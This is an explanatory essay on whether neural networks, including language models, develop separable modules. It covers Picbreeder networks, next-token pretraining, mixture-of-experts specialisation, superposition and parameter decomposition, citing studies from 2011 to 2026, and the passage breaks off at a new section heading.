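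Masks and clustering also gave different results for image classifiers. For each of ten kinds of photograph, Csordás and colleagues found weights whose removal greatly reduced accuracy on that kind and only slightly on the others. Without its airplane weights, for example, a network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues had found almost no such division by label. The two studies used different networks, but they also measured different things. A mask is trained to find the weights that serve a label, wherever they are, while clustering finds densely connected groups and then checks whether they serve a label. Clustering can therefore miss weights that specialise without forming a densely connected group.

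### The same skull, drawn two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each image came from a small network that received the position of a pixel and output its colour. Visitors chose the parents of the next generation from 15 images at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks, occasionally adding units and connections. Nobody set a final target. To make the second network, the researchers rearranged the first into layers, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

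Because the input is a position, one can draw the activity of any unit as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the other network, the 12 layers before the output show an irregular patchwork, and the left and right sides match only in the finished picture. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing weights in the other network distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Two other Picbreeder images showed the same contrast.

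Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised pattern a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that a network stores one concept as several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that functions that should be independent affect each other. The two adders show fracture with little entanglement. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce both fracture and entanglement.

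The tangled copying network looks organised when described by the sum and difference of its units, so the skull network might also look more organised if its activity were described differently. To test this, the researchers redrew its activity along the directions in which it varied most, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The skull network still looked disorganised, whereas the Picbreeder skull continued to change in meaningful ways. These checks make it unlikely that a simple change of description would make the network look organised, but the evidence consists mainly of pictures of three small networks and their counterparts, judged by eye.

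The comparison is relevant to what causes modularity because Picbreeder's visitors kept changing what they were looking for. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later images built on it. This resembles evolution under changing goals that have parts in common. However, the Picbreeder networks also started small and grew, and visitors probably favoured symmetry and other regularities. Any of these differences could have produced the tidier network.

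According to Kumar and colleagues, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder but gave it finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the networks that first produced those images. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, although a larger network isn't necessarily more tangled.

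The evidence for fracture in large models is more indirect. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese every time. Kumar and colleagues took this as clear evidence that it used different procedures for different objects. But it could also have used one addition procedure and misread the numbers of animals before adding them. GPT-4 answered both correctly, though Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell from this whether it had learned one general procedure or had just seen enough examples to cover both cases.

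They also recognise that training a network on one skull puts little pressure on it to learn that skulls in general are symmetric. They propose training a single network to draw two different skulls, then four, eight and eventually trillions. At some point, representing symmetry once might become more efficient than learning both sides of every skull separately. Or the network might accumulate more fragments as its pictures improved.

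## Whether next-token pretraining counts as a modularly varying environment

Language models get much broader training than a network that draws one skull. In pretraining, the first stage of that training, developers cut a huge collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss on a passage is

loss = −Σ log P(next token | earlier tokens)

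summed over its tokens. With logarithms to base 2, a model loses 2 bits if it gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, and 1 bit if it gave it one half. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over all the text.

In the biologists' experiments with modularly varying goals (MVG), the goal changed during training, successive goals shared subtasks, and the network had to change its weights after each switch. Predicting different kinds of text clearly involves shared subtasks, since a model needs English grammar to predict any English document well. It is less clear whether the goal changes during pretraining, or whether the model has to adapt after each change.

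### The case for treating text as a varying environment

Text about law, chess and programming draws on different skills, and a single article on copyright in chess software may need all of them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that predicting text requires the same kinds of computation that produced it. Continuing a conversation between two physicists requires physics, and completing "2534 + 7261 =" requires arithmetic. A large collection of text therefore presents familiar skills in a nearly unlimited number of new combinations, as randomly sampled goals were meant to do, whereas the retina task allowed only 16.

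Each document can also count as a new task. If a document applies an unstated rule to a list of examples, the model has to work out the rule from the first few and apply it to the rest, without any change to its weights. Components that work in every document are valuable for this. Induction heads, for instance, continue a pattern from earlier in the text, whatever the pattern is about. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work that found them in language models of different sizes.

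Finally, the weights change after every batch of text, and no two batches are the same. The 2022 team that tried to replicate the retina experiment wondered whether this randomness amounts to a varying goal. But the variation is usually tiny. If each batch contains 4,000 documents drawn at random, and 1 per cent of documents are legal, about two thirds of batches will contain between 34 and 46 legal documents. In the retina experiment, by contrast, the goal switched completely from "and" to "or".

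Rare skills are a partial exception. If one document in a million requires a particular skill, that skill will come up about once in 250 such batches, and the model has to retain it in between. This might favour storing rare skills where training on common ones won't overwrite them. But Ellefsen and colleagues' simulated animals had a similar need, and their networks were still less modular without a connection cost than with one.

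### The fixed average

The main objection is that pretraining has only one goal. If a share pᵢ of the text comes from domain i, and the model's average loss on that domain is Lᵢ, then training minimises

L = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ

Developers shuffle the documents, so the model faces nearly the same overall objective throughout training. Because the objective never switches, the model gains nothing from being able to adapt quickly.

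In a simplified version of the retina task, A is 1 if there is a left object and 0 if there isn't, and B does the same for the right. All four combinations are equally common. The goal is "A and B" half the time and "A or B" the other half.

| Training regime | What the best network computes | What has to change during training | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal alternates, with no cue | A + B > 1.5 for "and", A + B > 0.5 for "or" | The threshold, at every switch | 0 bits, except just after a switch |
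| Shuffled mixture, with no cue | The answer if A and B agree, otherwise a 50:50 guess | Nothing, once learned | 0.5 bits |
| Shuffled mixture, with a cue C (0 for "and", 1 for "or") | A + B + C > 1.5 | Nothing, once learned | 0 bits |

When the goal alternates without a cue in the input, the network gives wrong answers to half the inputs until its threshold changes. When the input contains a cue, as most text does, one fixed set of weights gives the right answer every time. If a document doesn't state the rule, its early examples serve as the cue. The model adapts through changes in its activity while its weights stay the same.

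By this standard pretraining is not MVG, because it lacks the step that was supposed to select for modules. Modules could still arise in other ways. A network that detects A and B once and uses the results for both goals needs fewer units than one that solves each goal separately, so limited capacity might favor shared parts. Bushnaq and colleagues' degeneracy argument and Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's theory of gene networks also don't need a changing goal.

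### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud and colleagues proposed a different reason to expect separable parts. Under their quantization hypothesis, a model's knowledge consists of discrete units, or quanta. Each quantum is a module that retrieves a fact or performs a basic skill, and a model either has it or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and larger models learn more of them.

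They assume that the k-th most common quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1). If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is useful, then after the model has learned n of them, the avoidable loss that remains is roughly

L − L_min ∝ 1/n^α

where L_min is the loss of a model with every quantum. The average loss would then fall smoothly as models grow, even though each skill arrives all at once. In Pythia, a family of language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083. Doubling the number of quanta would therefore remove only about 6 per cent of the avoidable loss.

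They tested the idea on an artificial problem that works like the cued retina example. Each input had 500 control bits, only one of which was on, and 100 task bits. The active control bit determined which three task bits mattered, and the network had to output whether an odd number of those three were on. Some of the 500 tasks were much more common than others. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on each task stayed level and then dropped suddenly, with common tasks generally learned before rare ones.

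A network can learn skills at different times and still store them in the same weights. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) makes this point, attributing the skills' apparent independence to training that proceeds in stages, since the network itself does not separate them.

The evidence from real text is weaker. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on a given token usually fell at several sizes rather than at just one. If quanta exist, most predictions must therefore use more than one. Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta inside the smallest Pythia model, using 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently. Two predictions that rely on the same module should depend on the same weights, so they calculated the gradient for each token, which shows how the loss responds to each weight, and sorted tokens with similar gradients into 400 clusters.

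Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model was continuing numerical sequences, but in most, it was predicting the same token each time, usually for a coherent reason. Cluster sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

Even perfect clusters would not show that the skills have separate wiring. If we scale the tangled copying network so that its hidden units hold (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the angle between the gradients for any two examples is the same as in the network with separate threads. This method therefore can't distinguish the two networks.

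Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also treated the quanta as independent, although some skills build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but compares the original model with a "domino" model, whose predictions seem to fit published scaling results better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still derives a scaling law from the original model. More recent support comes from work cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026). That work found sudden improvements on groups of examples, which the average loss had concealed.

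### Shared skills in a tangled network

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied how networks learn skills that build on each other and where they store those skills. They changed the control-bit problem so that several control bits could be on at once. In one experiment, each of four simple tasks depended on its own four task bits, and a composite task was to determine whether an odd number of the 16 task bits were on.

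None of 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples. When the training data contained all five tasks in equal amounts, 27 of 40 learned it, although only a fifth of their examples were composite. They probably succeeded by solving the simple tasks in their first hidden layer and combining the answers in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer succeeded in 19 runs and took much longer.

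This result supports part of the case for modularity. The networks apparently built a complex skill out of simple ones, even though the average loss was fixed and the input always identified the task. They had almost no chance of learning the composite task without building on the simple ones. Csordás and colleagues' networks had learned two adders when one would have been enough, but that duplication was only wasteful and didn't stop them from learning the task.

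Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark then tested whether unrelated skills end up in different parts of a network. They trained networks on six simple tasks and two composite ones. Each composite task combined three of the simple tasks, with no overlap between the two, so a modular network could have used a separate set of neurons for each composite task. The network they visualized was densely connected, with no obvious structure.

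They next removed as many neurons as they could, starting with those that mattered least to one composite task, while a little extra training could still restore that task. The other composite task often partly survived. The overlap between the two tasks depended heavily on the random starting weights. In some networks the tasks were separate enough that keeping one destroyed the other, so the same data and training method can produce networks that differ a lot in modularity.

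A penalty on each neuron's weights made the pruning cleaner, and the unwanted task could no longer be recovered. But training with the penalty used only the wanted task, so nothing rewarded the network for keeping the other. The result shows that a penalty can help remove a skill, but not that it would separate two skills into different modules if the network needed both.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to one that only predicts Python code. They removed either the neurons with the lowest estimated importance to Python or random neurons, then trained the models further on Python. The targeted removal worked no better than the random removal. They concluded that the relevant features do not seem to sit in a distinct set of Python neurons, at least not one their method could identify. The further training may have hidden a real difference by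 repairing the damage, and a better pruning method might have found one. They also tested the pruned models only on Python, so it's unknown whether the models lost other skills.

### What experts specialise in

Many current language models have divisions built in. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The designers create the experts, but training determines what each one does. If pretraining favours modules that match parts of the world, we might expect one expert to handle law and another to handle chess.

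Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found narrower specialists. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts, using the 20 passages in which each expert contributed most. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another responded to text about Iran's administrative geography. A second language model used the descriptions to tell each expert's passages from those of other experts, and most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad subjects or particular tokens.

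In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found less evidence that each expert has one coherent subject. For each expert, they found the 20 input features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped them by meaning. All 20 features would fall into one group if the expert had one coherent subject, while random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. The averages were 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so a typical expert serves many unrelated purposes. The two studies may differ because Herbst and colleagues described each expert from its strongest contributions, which could miss its minor functions.

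A router multiplies the model's internal representation of a token by a table of weights, so tokens with similar representations go to similar experts, whatever makes them similar. The router has no direct access to the subject of the text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, use this mechanism to explain why patterns of expert use often make little sense to people. When different models answered the same mathematical question, their use of experts overlapped by about 60 per cent, no more than for entirely different questions.

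Specialisation by subject is easier to find by looking at neurons across all the experts in a layer than by looking at each expert as a unit. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, identified the 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most to text from a given domain, such as medicine or code. Across six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent. Chance would give about 6 per cent. The neurons for a domain were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts were also used for other domains.

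The top neurons depended on the format of the text as well as its subject. Multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same subject shared only about 35 per cent of them. An auditor who found the medical neurons by asking multiple-choice questions might miss many of those the model uses to write medical advice.

Some of this mixing may come from the training procedure. Developers usually add a loss that pushes the router to use all the experts equally. If they calculate this loss over only a few documents at a time, and those documents are all about law, it pushes the router to spread legal text across every expert. Lasy and colleagues suggest this is one reason experts take on unrelated subjects.

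Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed the procedure so that the router first chose a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document had to use experts from that pool. They also balanced the use of experts over a much larger set of documents. Nobody labelled the documents by subject. They trained both this model (EMO) and a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens, then kept only the experts most relevant to a given subject.

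| Share of experts kept | Drop in accuracy, EMO | Drop in accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 percentage point | About 10 percentage points |
| 12.5% | About 3 percentage points | About 15 percentage points |

When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts they used, EMO's groups included health and US politics, while the standard model's included prepositions and definite articles. When both models could use all their experts, they performed about equally, although EMO was slightly worse on several tests. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, EMO scored 12.0 per cent and the standard model scored 13.9 per cent.

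This comparison is the most direct evidence here on whether separable data is enough. The text had enough structure to produce modules that match subjects, but ordinary pretraining on it did not produce them. Adding the document rule did, perhaps because the subject usually changes when a document ends. However, both models had built-in experts, so the result may not apply to networks without them.

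### Later training starts from a formed network

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on chosen examples and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks such as solving mathematical problems or repairing software. This stage can resemble MVG more closely than pretraining does. If a developer trains the model on one environment after another, the goal switches, the weights have to change, and the environments share subtasks such as reading instructions and planning. But if the developer mixes the environments in every batch and each prompt describes the task, the model is again trained on a fixed average of the goals, with the prompt indicating which one applies.

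Even when the goals switch, the network has already been pretrained. Zhou and colleagues ranked a model's neurons by importance at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and measured how well neighbouring rankings agreed. The median correlations were 0.842 to 0.939 during pretraining and 0.997 to 0.998 during later training, where 1 means an identical order. Later training therefore seems to preserve most of the network's existing organisation. However, the amount of training between checkpoints may differ between the stages, and the stability of a ranking does not measure modularity. A developer who uses much more reinforcement learning might also change the network more.

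It seems possible for a model to reorganise late in training. When Wang and colleagues applied their document rule to a standard pretrained model, it showed signs of modularity, though training with the rule from the beginning worked better.

### Shuffled against switched training

None of these studies isolates the effect of switching. To do that, an experimenter would train two networks from the same starting weights on the same examples. One network would get them shuffled, and the other would get them in long runs of a single domain or task. The experimenter would have to try several run lengths, since Clune and colleagues found that the effect of varying goals depends on how often they change.

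The control-bit problem with two unrelated composite tasks is a good starting point, because the experimenter knows in advance which skills a modular network should separate. The experiment should run both with and without the control bits. With them, a network might eventually learn one set of weights that serves every task, so it would no longer have to adapt when the task switches. Another comparison should use tasks with no shared subtasks, because any switching can make a network forget what it learned earlier, and that could also change its structure.

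Both networks would then get the same final stage of shuffled training, to bring them to equal performance and see whether any modules survive. The main measurement would be how often keeping one composite task destroys the other. Because the results vary so much with the starting weights, the experimenter would need dozens of pairs of networks. If the switched networks separated the tasks more often, the shuffling in ordinary pretraining would be an obstacle to modularity. If they didn't, switching goals would be a poor explanation for whatever modules language models have.

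## Superposition as a reason to expect tangled networks

The arguments for modules so far assume that a network has room to keep its functions apart. But a language model has far more useful properties of its input to track than it has neurons, the units in its layers. If each neuron tracked only one property, the model would have to ignore most of these properties. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Pressure to fit in as many features as possible could therefore tangle a network even when its tasks separate neatly.

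### Two features in one neuron

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to analyse in detail. Each network received a list of numbers, x, compressed it into a shorter list, h, and had to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in x stood for one feature and was usually zero, but otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, counting errors on more important features more heavily.

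In the smallest case, two features have to pass through one neuron. The network can keep the first and always guess the average value of the second, or it can store both as h = x₁ − x₂. If it stores both, the first output is h when h is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second is −h when h is negative and 0 otherwise. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and both outputs are correct. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 0.6, then h is −0.6 and both outputs are still correct. Errors occur when both features are active. For example, if x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.6, then h is 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0.

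Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability p, independently of the other. The average loss is then p/3 − p²/4 for keeping one feature and p²/3 for sharing the neuron.

| How often each feature is active | Loss if the neuron keeps one feature | Loss if the features share the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
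| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better when each feature is active less than about 57 per cent of the time, and for rare features it is better by a factor of about 100. Most features of text are active far less than 57 per cent of the time. For example, few sentences mention any particular person or chess opening.

Elhage and colleagues trained many such networks, varying how often the features were active and how important the second one was. The second feature could go unlearned, share the neuron or take it over. They call the shift between these outcomes a phase change because the best arrangement jumps from one to another rather than changing gradually. With five features and two neurons, the networks stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At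 90 per cent, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The ReLU is essential to this. Without it, the interference between overlapping features always outweighs the benefit of storing extra features, so a purely linear network never stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", because they had chosen the features themselves and made them sparse.

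### How much room a large layer has

Larger layers have much more room for overlapping features. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, and each active feature adds a vector of length 1 in its own random direction in the 4,096-dimensional space of activations. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the activations extend in that feature's direction. The reading is 1 if the feature is active alone. Every other active feature overlaps slightly with that direction, which raises or lowers the reading at random, typically by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64.

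If 40 other features are active, their overlaps partly cancel, and the total noise is about √40/64, or 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 reliably separates active features from inactive ones, because noise would push an inactive feature past it only about once in five million readings. Even if the layer stored a million features, it would produce only about one false alarm for every five inputs.

With 400 other features active, the noise rises to 0.31, and about 55,000 out of a million inactive features cross the threshold and are wrongly read as active. The number of features active at once therefore limits the layer far more than the number it stores. One could draw more than 100,000 random directions in this space before expecting any two to overlap by more than 0.1, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

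### Circuits that share neurons

Storing features is only useful if the network can also compute with them. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks could compute absolute values in superposition. Each absolute value normally takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, but these networks handled several numbers with overlapping sets of neurons.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a theoretical construction called ping-pong superposition. In it, layers of only 21 neurons can run 64 circuits, or small computations, as long as only one is active at a time. Groups of eight circuits use exactly the same neurons at one end.

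Computation makes noise more of a problem, because one layer's errors become the next layer's input. If each of 25 layers added independent noise of 0.1, the total would be about 0.5, enough to confuse an active feature with an inactive one. A neuron can prevent this build-up by subtracting 0.5 from its reading before applying a ReLU, which turns noise of 0.1 into exactly zero. Noise stays manageable if few circuits run at once and the network keeps removing it along the way.

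### Why sharing cuts across subjects

A network with superposition could still have modules made of neurons. For example, legal features could share one group of neurons and chess features another. But features that share a neuron cause errors only when they are active at the same time. Features of the same subject are often active together, so this arrangement would tend to cause more errors than sharing neurons across subjects.

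Suppose a network has two neurons and four features. Legal documents contain two features, L₁ and L₂, that vary independently, and chess documents contain two others, C₁ and C₂. No document covers both subjects. A modular network would use one neuron for L₁ − L₂ and the other for C₁ − C₂, and would make errors on every document. A network that stores L₁ − C₁ in one neuron and L₂ − C₂ in the other makes no errors. The second network therefore has lower loss, although each of its neurons represents features from both subjects.

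Superposition conflicts with the prediction that, in a modular environment, requirements that vary separately will get separate parts. It gives us reason to expect features that occur separately to share neurons. If neurons are scarce and useful features occur rarely, we should not expect an AI system's modules to be groups of neurons, however modular its environment.

The pressure toward superposition is weaker for common features. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, the most important features initially kept their own dimensions while the less important ones began to overlap. Real models don't mix features completely either, since mixture-of-experts models use partly different neurons for different domains. A connection cost would also counteract the pressure by rewarding a network for placing the features it combines near each other.

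### From neurons to pieces of the weights

A defender of the prediction can reply that researchers have looked for modules in the wrong place. The modules might be combinations of neurons, called subspaces, which the 2022 team had begun to consider. Such combinations can separate the two inputs of the tangled copying network.

But that network has as many neurons as features. Five features in two dimensions have only two axes to share, so no choice of axes can give each feature its own. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of a much larger and sparser one, in which every feature has its own neuron. The modules might belong to that larger network, which a researcher would have to reconstruct from the smaller network's weights.

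Parameter decomposition attempts this by writing all of a network's weights, θ, as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

There can be more components than neurons, and one component can spread over many neurons or several layers. In the tangled copying network, for example, the table of weights into the hidden units (x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂) splits like this, with a semicolon between rows:

(1, 1; 1, −1) = (1, 0; 1, 0) + (0, 1; 0, −1)

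The first component uses only x₁ and the second uses only x₂. Deleting the second component doesn't change the result whenever x₂ is zero. So the network has one part for each input, although neither part is a group of neurons.

This split is natural only if one of the inputs is often zero. If both are always active, the network needs both components every time, and a split by hidden unit would be just as good. What counts as a part therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

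*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It trains the components so that they add up to the original weights, each is as simple as possible, and any one input needs as few of them as possible. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the most influential components and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. To keep the components simple, it penalises those that act on many directions or span many layers.

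They tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One was a network from Elhage and colleagues' study, one had to compute more functions than it had neurons, and one spread such computations over several layers. They reported that the method recovered the right mechanisms in all three "up to a small error".

This method was impractical for larger networks. Each component contains as many numbers as the network has weights, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. The results also depended heavily on the training settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems enough to decompose slightly larger models. Its components are rank-one matrices, which read one direction from a layer's input and write one direction to its output. In the small language model described below,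 each component takes at most 3,840 numbers.

They also replaced the gradient estimates with direct tests. A second neural network predicts each component's causal importance for a given input, from 0 to 1. The method then turns the components down by random amounts, but never below their predicted importance. A component with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be set anywhere between on and off. If the output changes, the predictions or the components were wrong, and training adjusts both.

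### Splitting a language model into 10,000 components

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition, on a complete but small language model. It had four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the tables that translate between tokens and activations. The new method turns down unimportant components at random, as the earlier one did, and also searches for the settings that do the most damage.

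The method also penalises components that are active too often, because it could otherwise merge unrelated mechanisms. In ping-pong superposition, for example, eight circuits that share neurons at one end add up to a single rank-one matrix, so nothing in the earlier method would favour separating them. The new penalty for one component used on 2,000 tokens is about 10 per cent higher than the combined penalty for two components used on 1,000 tokens each.

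The resulting decomposition used about 10,000 components, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Many had a recognisable role. For example, one responded to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

Some of the best evidence for looking beyond the units a model's designers defined comes from the model's attention heads. Several heads in one layer drew information from the previous few tokens. The researchers traced this to a pair of components that spanned the heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other components in the same weight matrix had very little effect. Someone who studied each head separately would have mistaken this one mechanism for several.

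To find out how much of the model the components explain, the researchers ran it with different sets of components switched on. The last column of the table compares each result with the original model partway through its training. For example, 12 per cent means the reconstruction predicts text only as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training.

| Components switched on | Loss | Share of the original training |
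|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others turned partly down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that replacing a single GPT-4 layer with 16 million learned features had earlier recovered 10 per cent, although figures from such different models are hard to compare. The reconstruction also usually produced text similar to the original's.

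Still, a large part of the model's skill remains unexplained. The clearest evidence is in the third and fourth rows. The model predicts better when the components that the method assigns zero importance are partly on than when they are off, so together they must contain something useful.

The method also found surprisingly few components for a model that should be full of superposition. Each of the 24 decomposed weight matrices can act on at most 768 independent directions, for a total of 18,432. The method found only about 10,000 components, although it had 38,912 available. Perhaps a model this small uses little superposition in its weights, or perhaps the method misses many of the rare mechanisms that superposition makes room for.

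Other methods avoid decomposing a whole model. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, look only for the components that process chosen inputs and leave everything else to one large catch-all component. They report that this recovers reproducible circuits in toy models and small language models, and they extracted a part that handles only CSS, the language that styles web pages. The catch-all saves computation but leaves most of the model undivided.

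### Could the method find parts in anything?

If one can rewrite any network as a sum of sparse parts, finding such parts is not evidence that the network is modular. Bushnaq and colleagues show that this is a real danger. For each training example, one can define a component that produces the right output for that example alone, and label it unimportant for all the others. One can then add a final component that makes the total match the original weights, and label it unimportant everywhere.

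This decomposition adds up to the correct weights, uses one component per input and reproduces every output on the training data. But it's a lookup table that one could make without looking inside the network, so it doesn't show how the network works. A decomposition can therefore be sparse and accurate without identifying the network's real parts.

An investigator can rule out the lookup table by switching supposedly unimportant components on and off in any combination. Switching on the component invented for one example while the network processes another will usually ruin the output. If the components are real, those needed for two inputs should still work for both when they are all on together. The investigator could then combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole network.

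The 2026 decomposition passes this test only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues let a search algorithm choose how far to turn down the unimportant components, then measured how much the model's predictions changed from the original, with zero meaning no change. The change was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Turning down some combinations of "unimportant" components therefore changes the predictions completely.

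Superposition may be responsible for some of these failures. Suppose 10,000 unused components each raise or lower a reading by 0.001. Removing half of them at random shifts the reading by about 0.07, because their effects mostly cancel. Removing only those that lower the reading raises it by about 5. No decomposition of a noisy network could survive removals chosen this way, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable. But they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, so there is no agreed threshold for passing the one test that separates real parts from invented ones.

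They also tested whether the method uses more components when more are available. They ran it with half, the same, twice and four times the original number of available components, and it used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, counting those active at least once in a million tokens. Transcoders, which are wide replacement layers that imitate the originals with few active units, used nearly all the units they were given. The stable count is good evidence that the number of components used reflects something about the network.

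It is less clear whether the decomposition finds the *same* components each time. The researchers repeated it from different random starting points and looked for each component's best match in another run. A similarity of 1 means an identical direction and 0 means an unrelated one.

| What the runs had to agree on | Average similarity of the best match |
|---|---|
| Directions that components read | 0.52 |
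| Directions that components write | 0.48 |
| Whole components | 0.28 |
| Directions before any training | 0.13 |
| Whole components before any training | 0.01 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained to match each layer | 0.81 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained to match the final output | 0.44 |

The runs agree far more than they would by chance, so the network constrains which parts the method finds. But a cosine similarity of 0.5 is a loose match, equivalent to an angle of 60 degrees. Two investigators could use the same method on the same model and get noticeably different lists of parts.

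Better agreement wouldn't settle the matter either, since a method's training objective can keep producing the same artefacts. The transcoders with a similarity of 0.81 are the most consistent in the table, yet transcoders trained the same way split their features into narrower ones whenever they were made larger.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have no single correct decomposition. There might be many equally faithful ways to divide one network, just as degeneracy lets many settings of the weights compute the same function. If so, disagreement between runs would not mean that the parts are false, but "the modules of this network" would be less definite than the original prediction assumed.

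We can also measure the residue by checking how much of a network has a simple description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model describe when each weight mattered, then tested the descriptions on new text. A single short description worked for 12 to 31 per cent of the weights in two networks trained to have few connections, and for a smaller share in two ordinary networks. Superposition would lead us to expect a smaller share in ordinary networks, since a weight that serves many features has no single purpose. The result is therefore stronger evidence against treating individual weights as a network's parts than against treating components spread over many weights that way.

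### Components that still interact

Even a perfect list of components would not show that a network is modular, because the components might still interact heavily. The method favors components that are rarely needed, but it does not directly favor ones that interact little. With 205 components active on a token, 20,910 pairs could interact, and an investigator who changed one component might have to check its effects on all the rest.

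Bushnaq and colleagues traced how strongly some components influence others, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain what the influence does. Their early results suggested that interactions at the model's neurons may be simpler than in the worst case. They also developed a way to group components into larger units, but rarely used it and did not tune it carefully. The components may therefore be more like screws and wires than like the organs or car parts that inspired the prediction.

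A more practical test is to change one component and see if the result matches the prediction. The researchers picked a component that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and rewrote its output direction so that the model would predict a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights, produced the change with fewer side effects than the edit when trained on 947 examples. With only 10 examples, LoRA did less damage than the edit to the text around the emoticons but more to text elsewhere.

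So one part of the model was separate enough that a person could change it by hand and get roughly the intended result. But the researchers acknowledge that they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few components used only for emoticons.

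## Where capabilities sit in large language models

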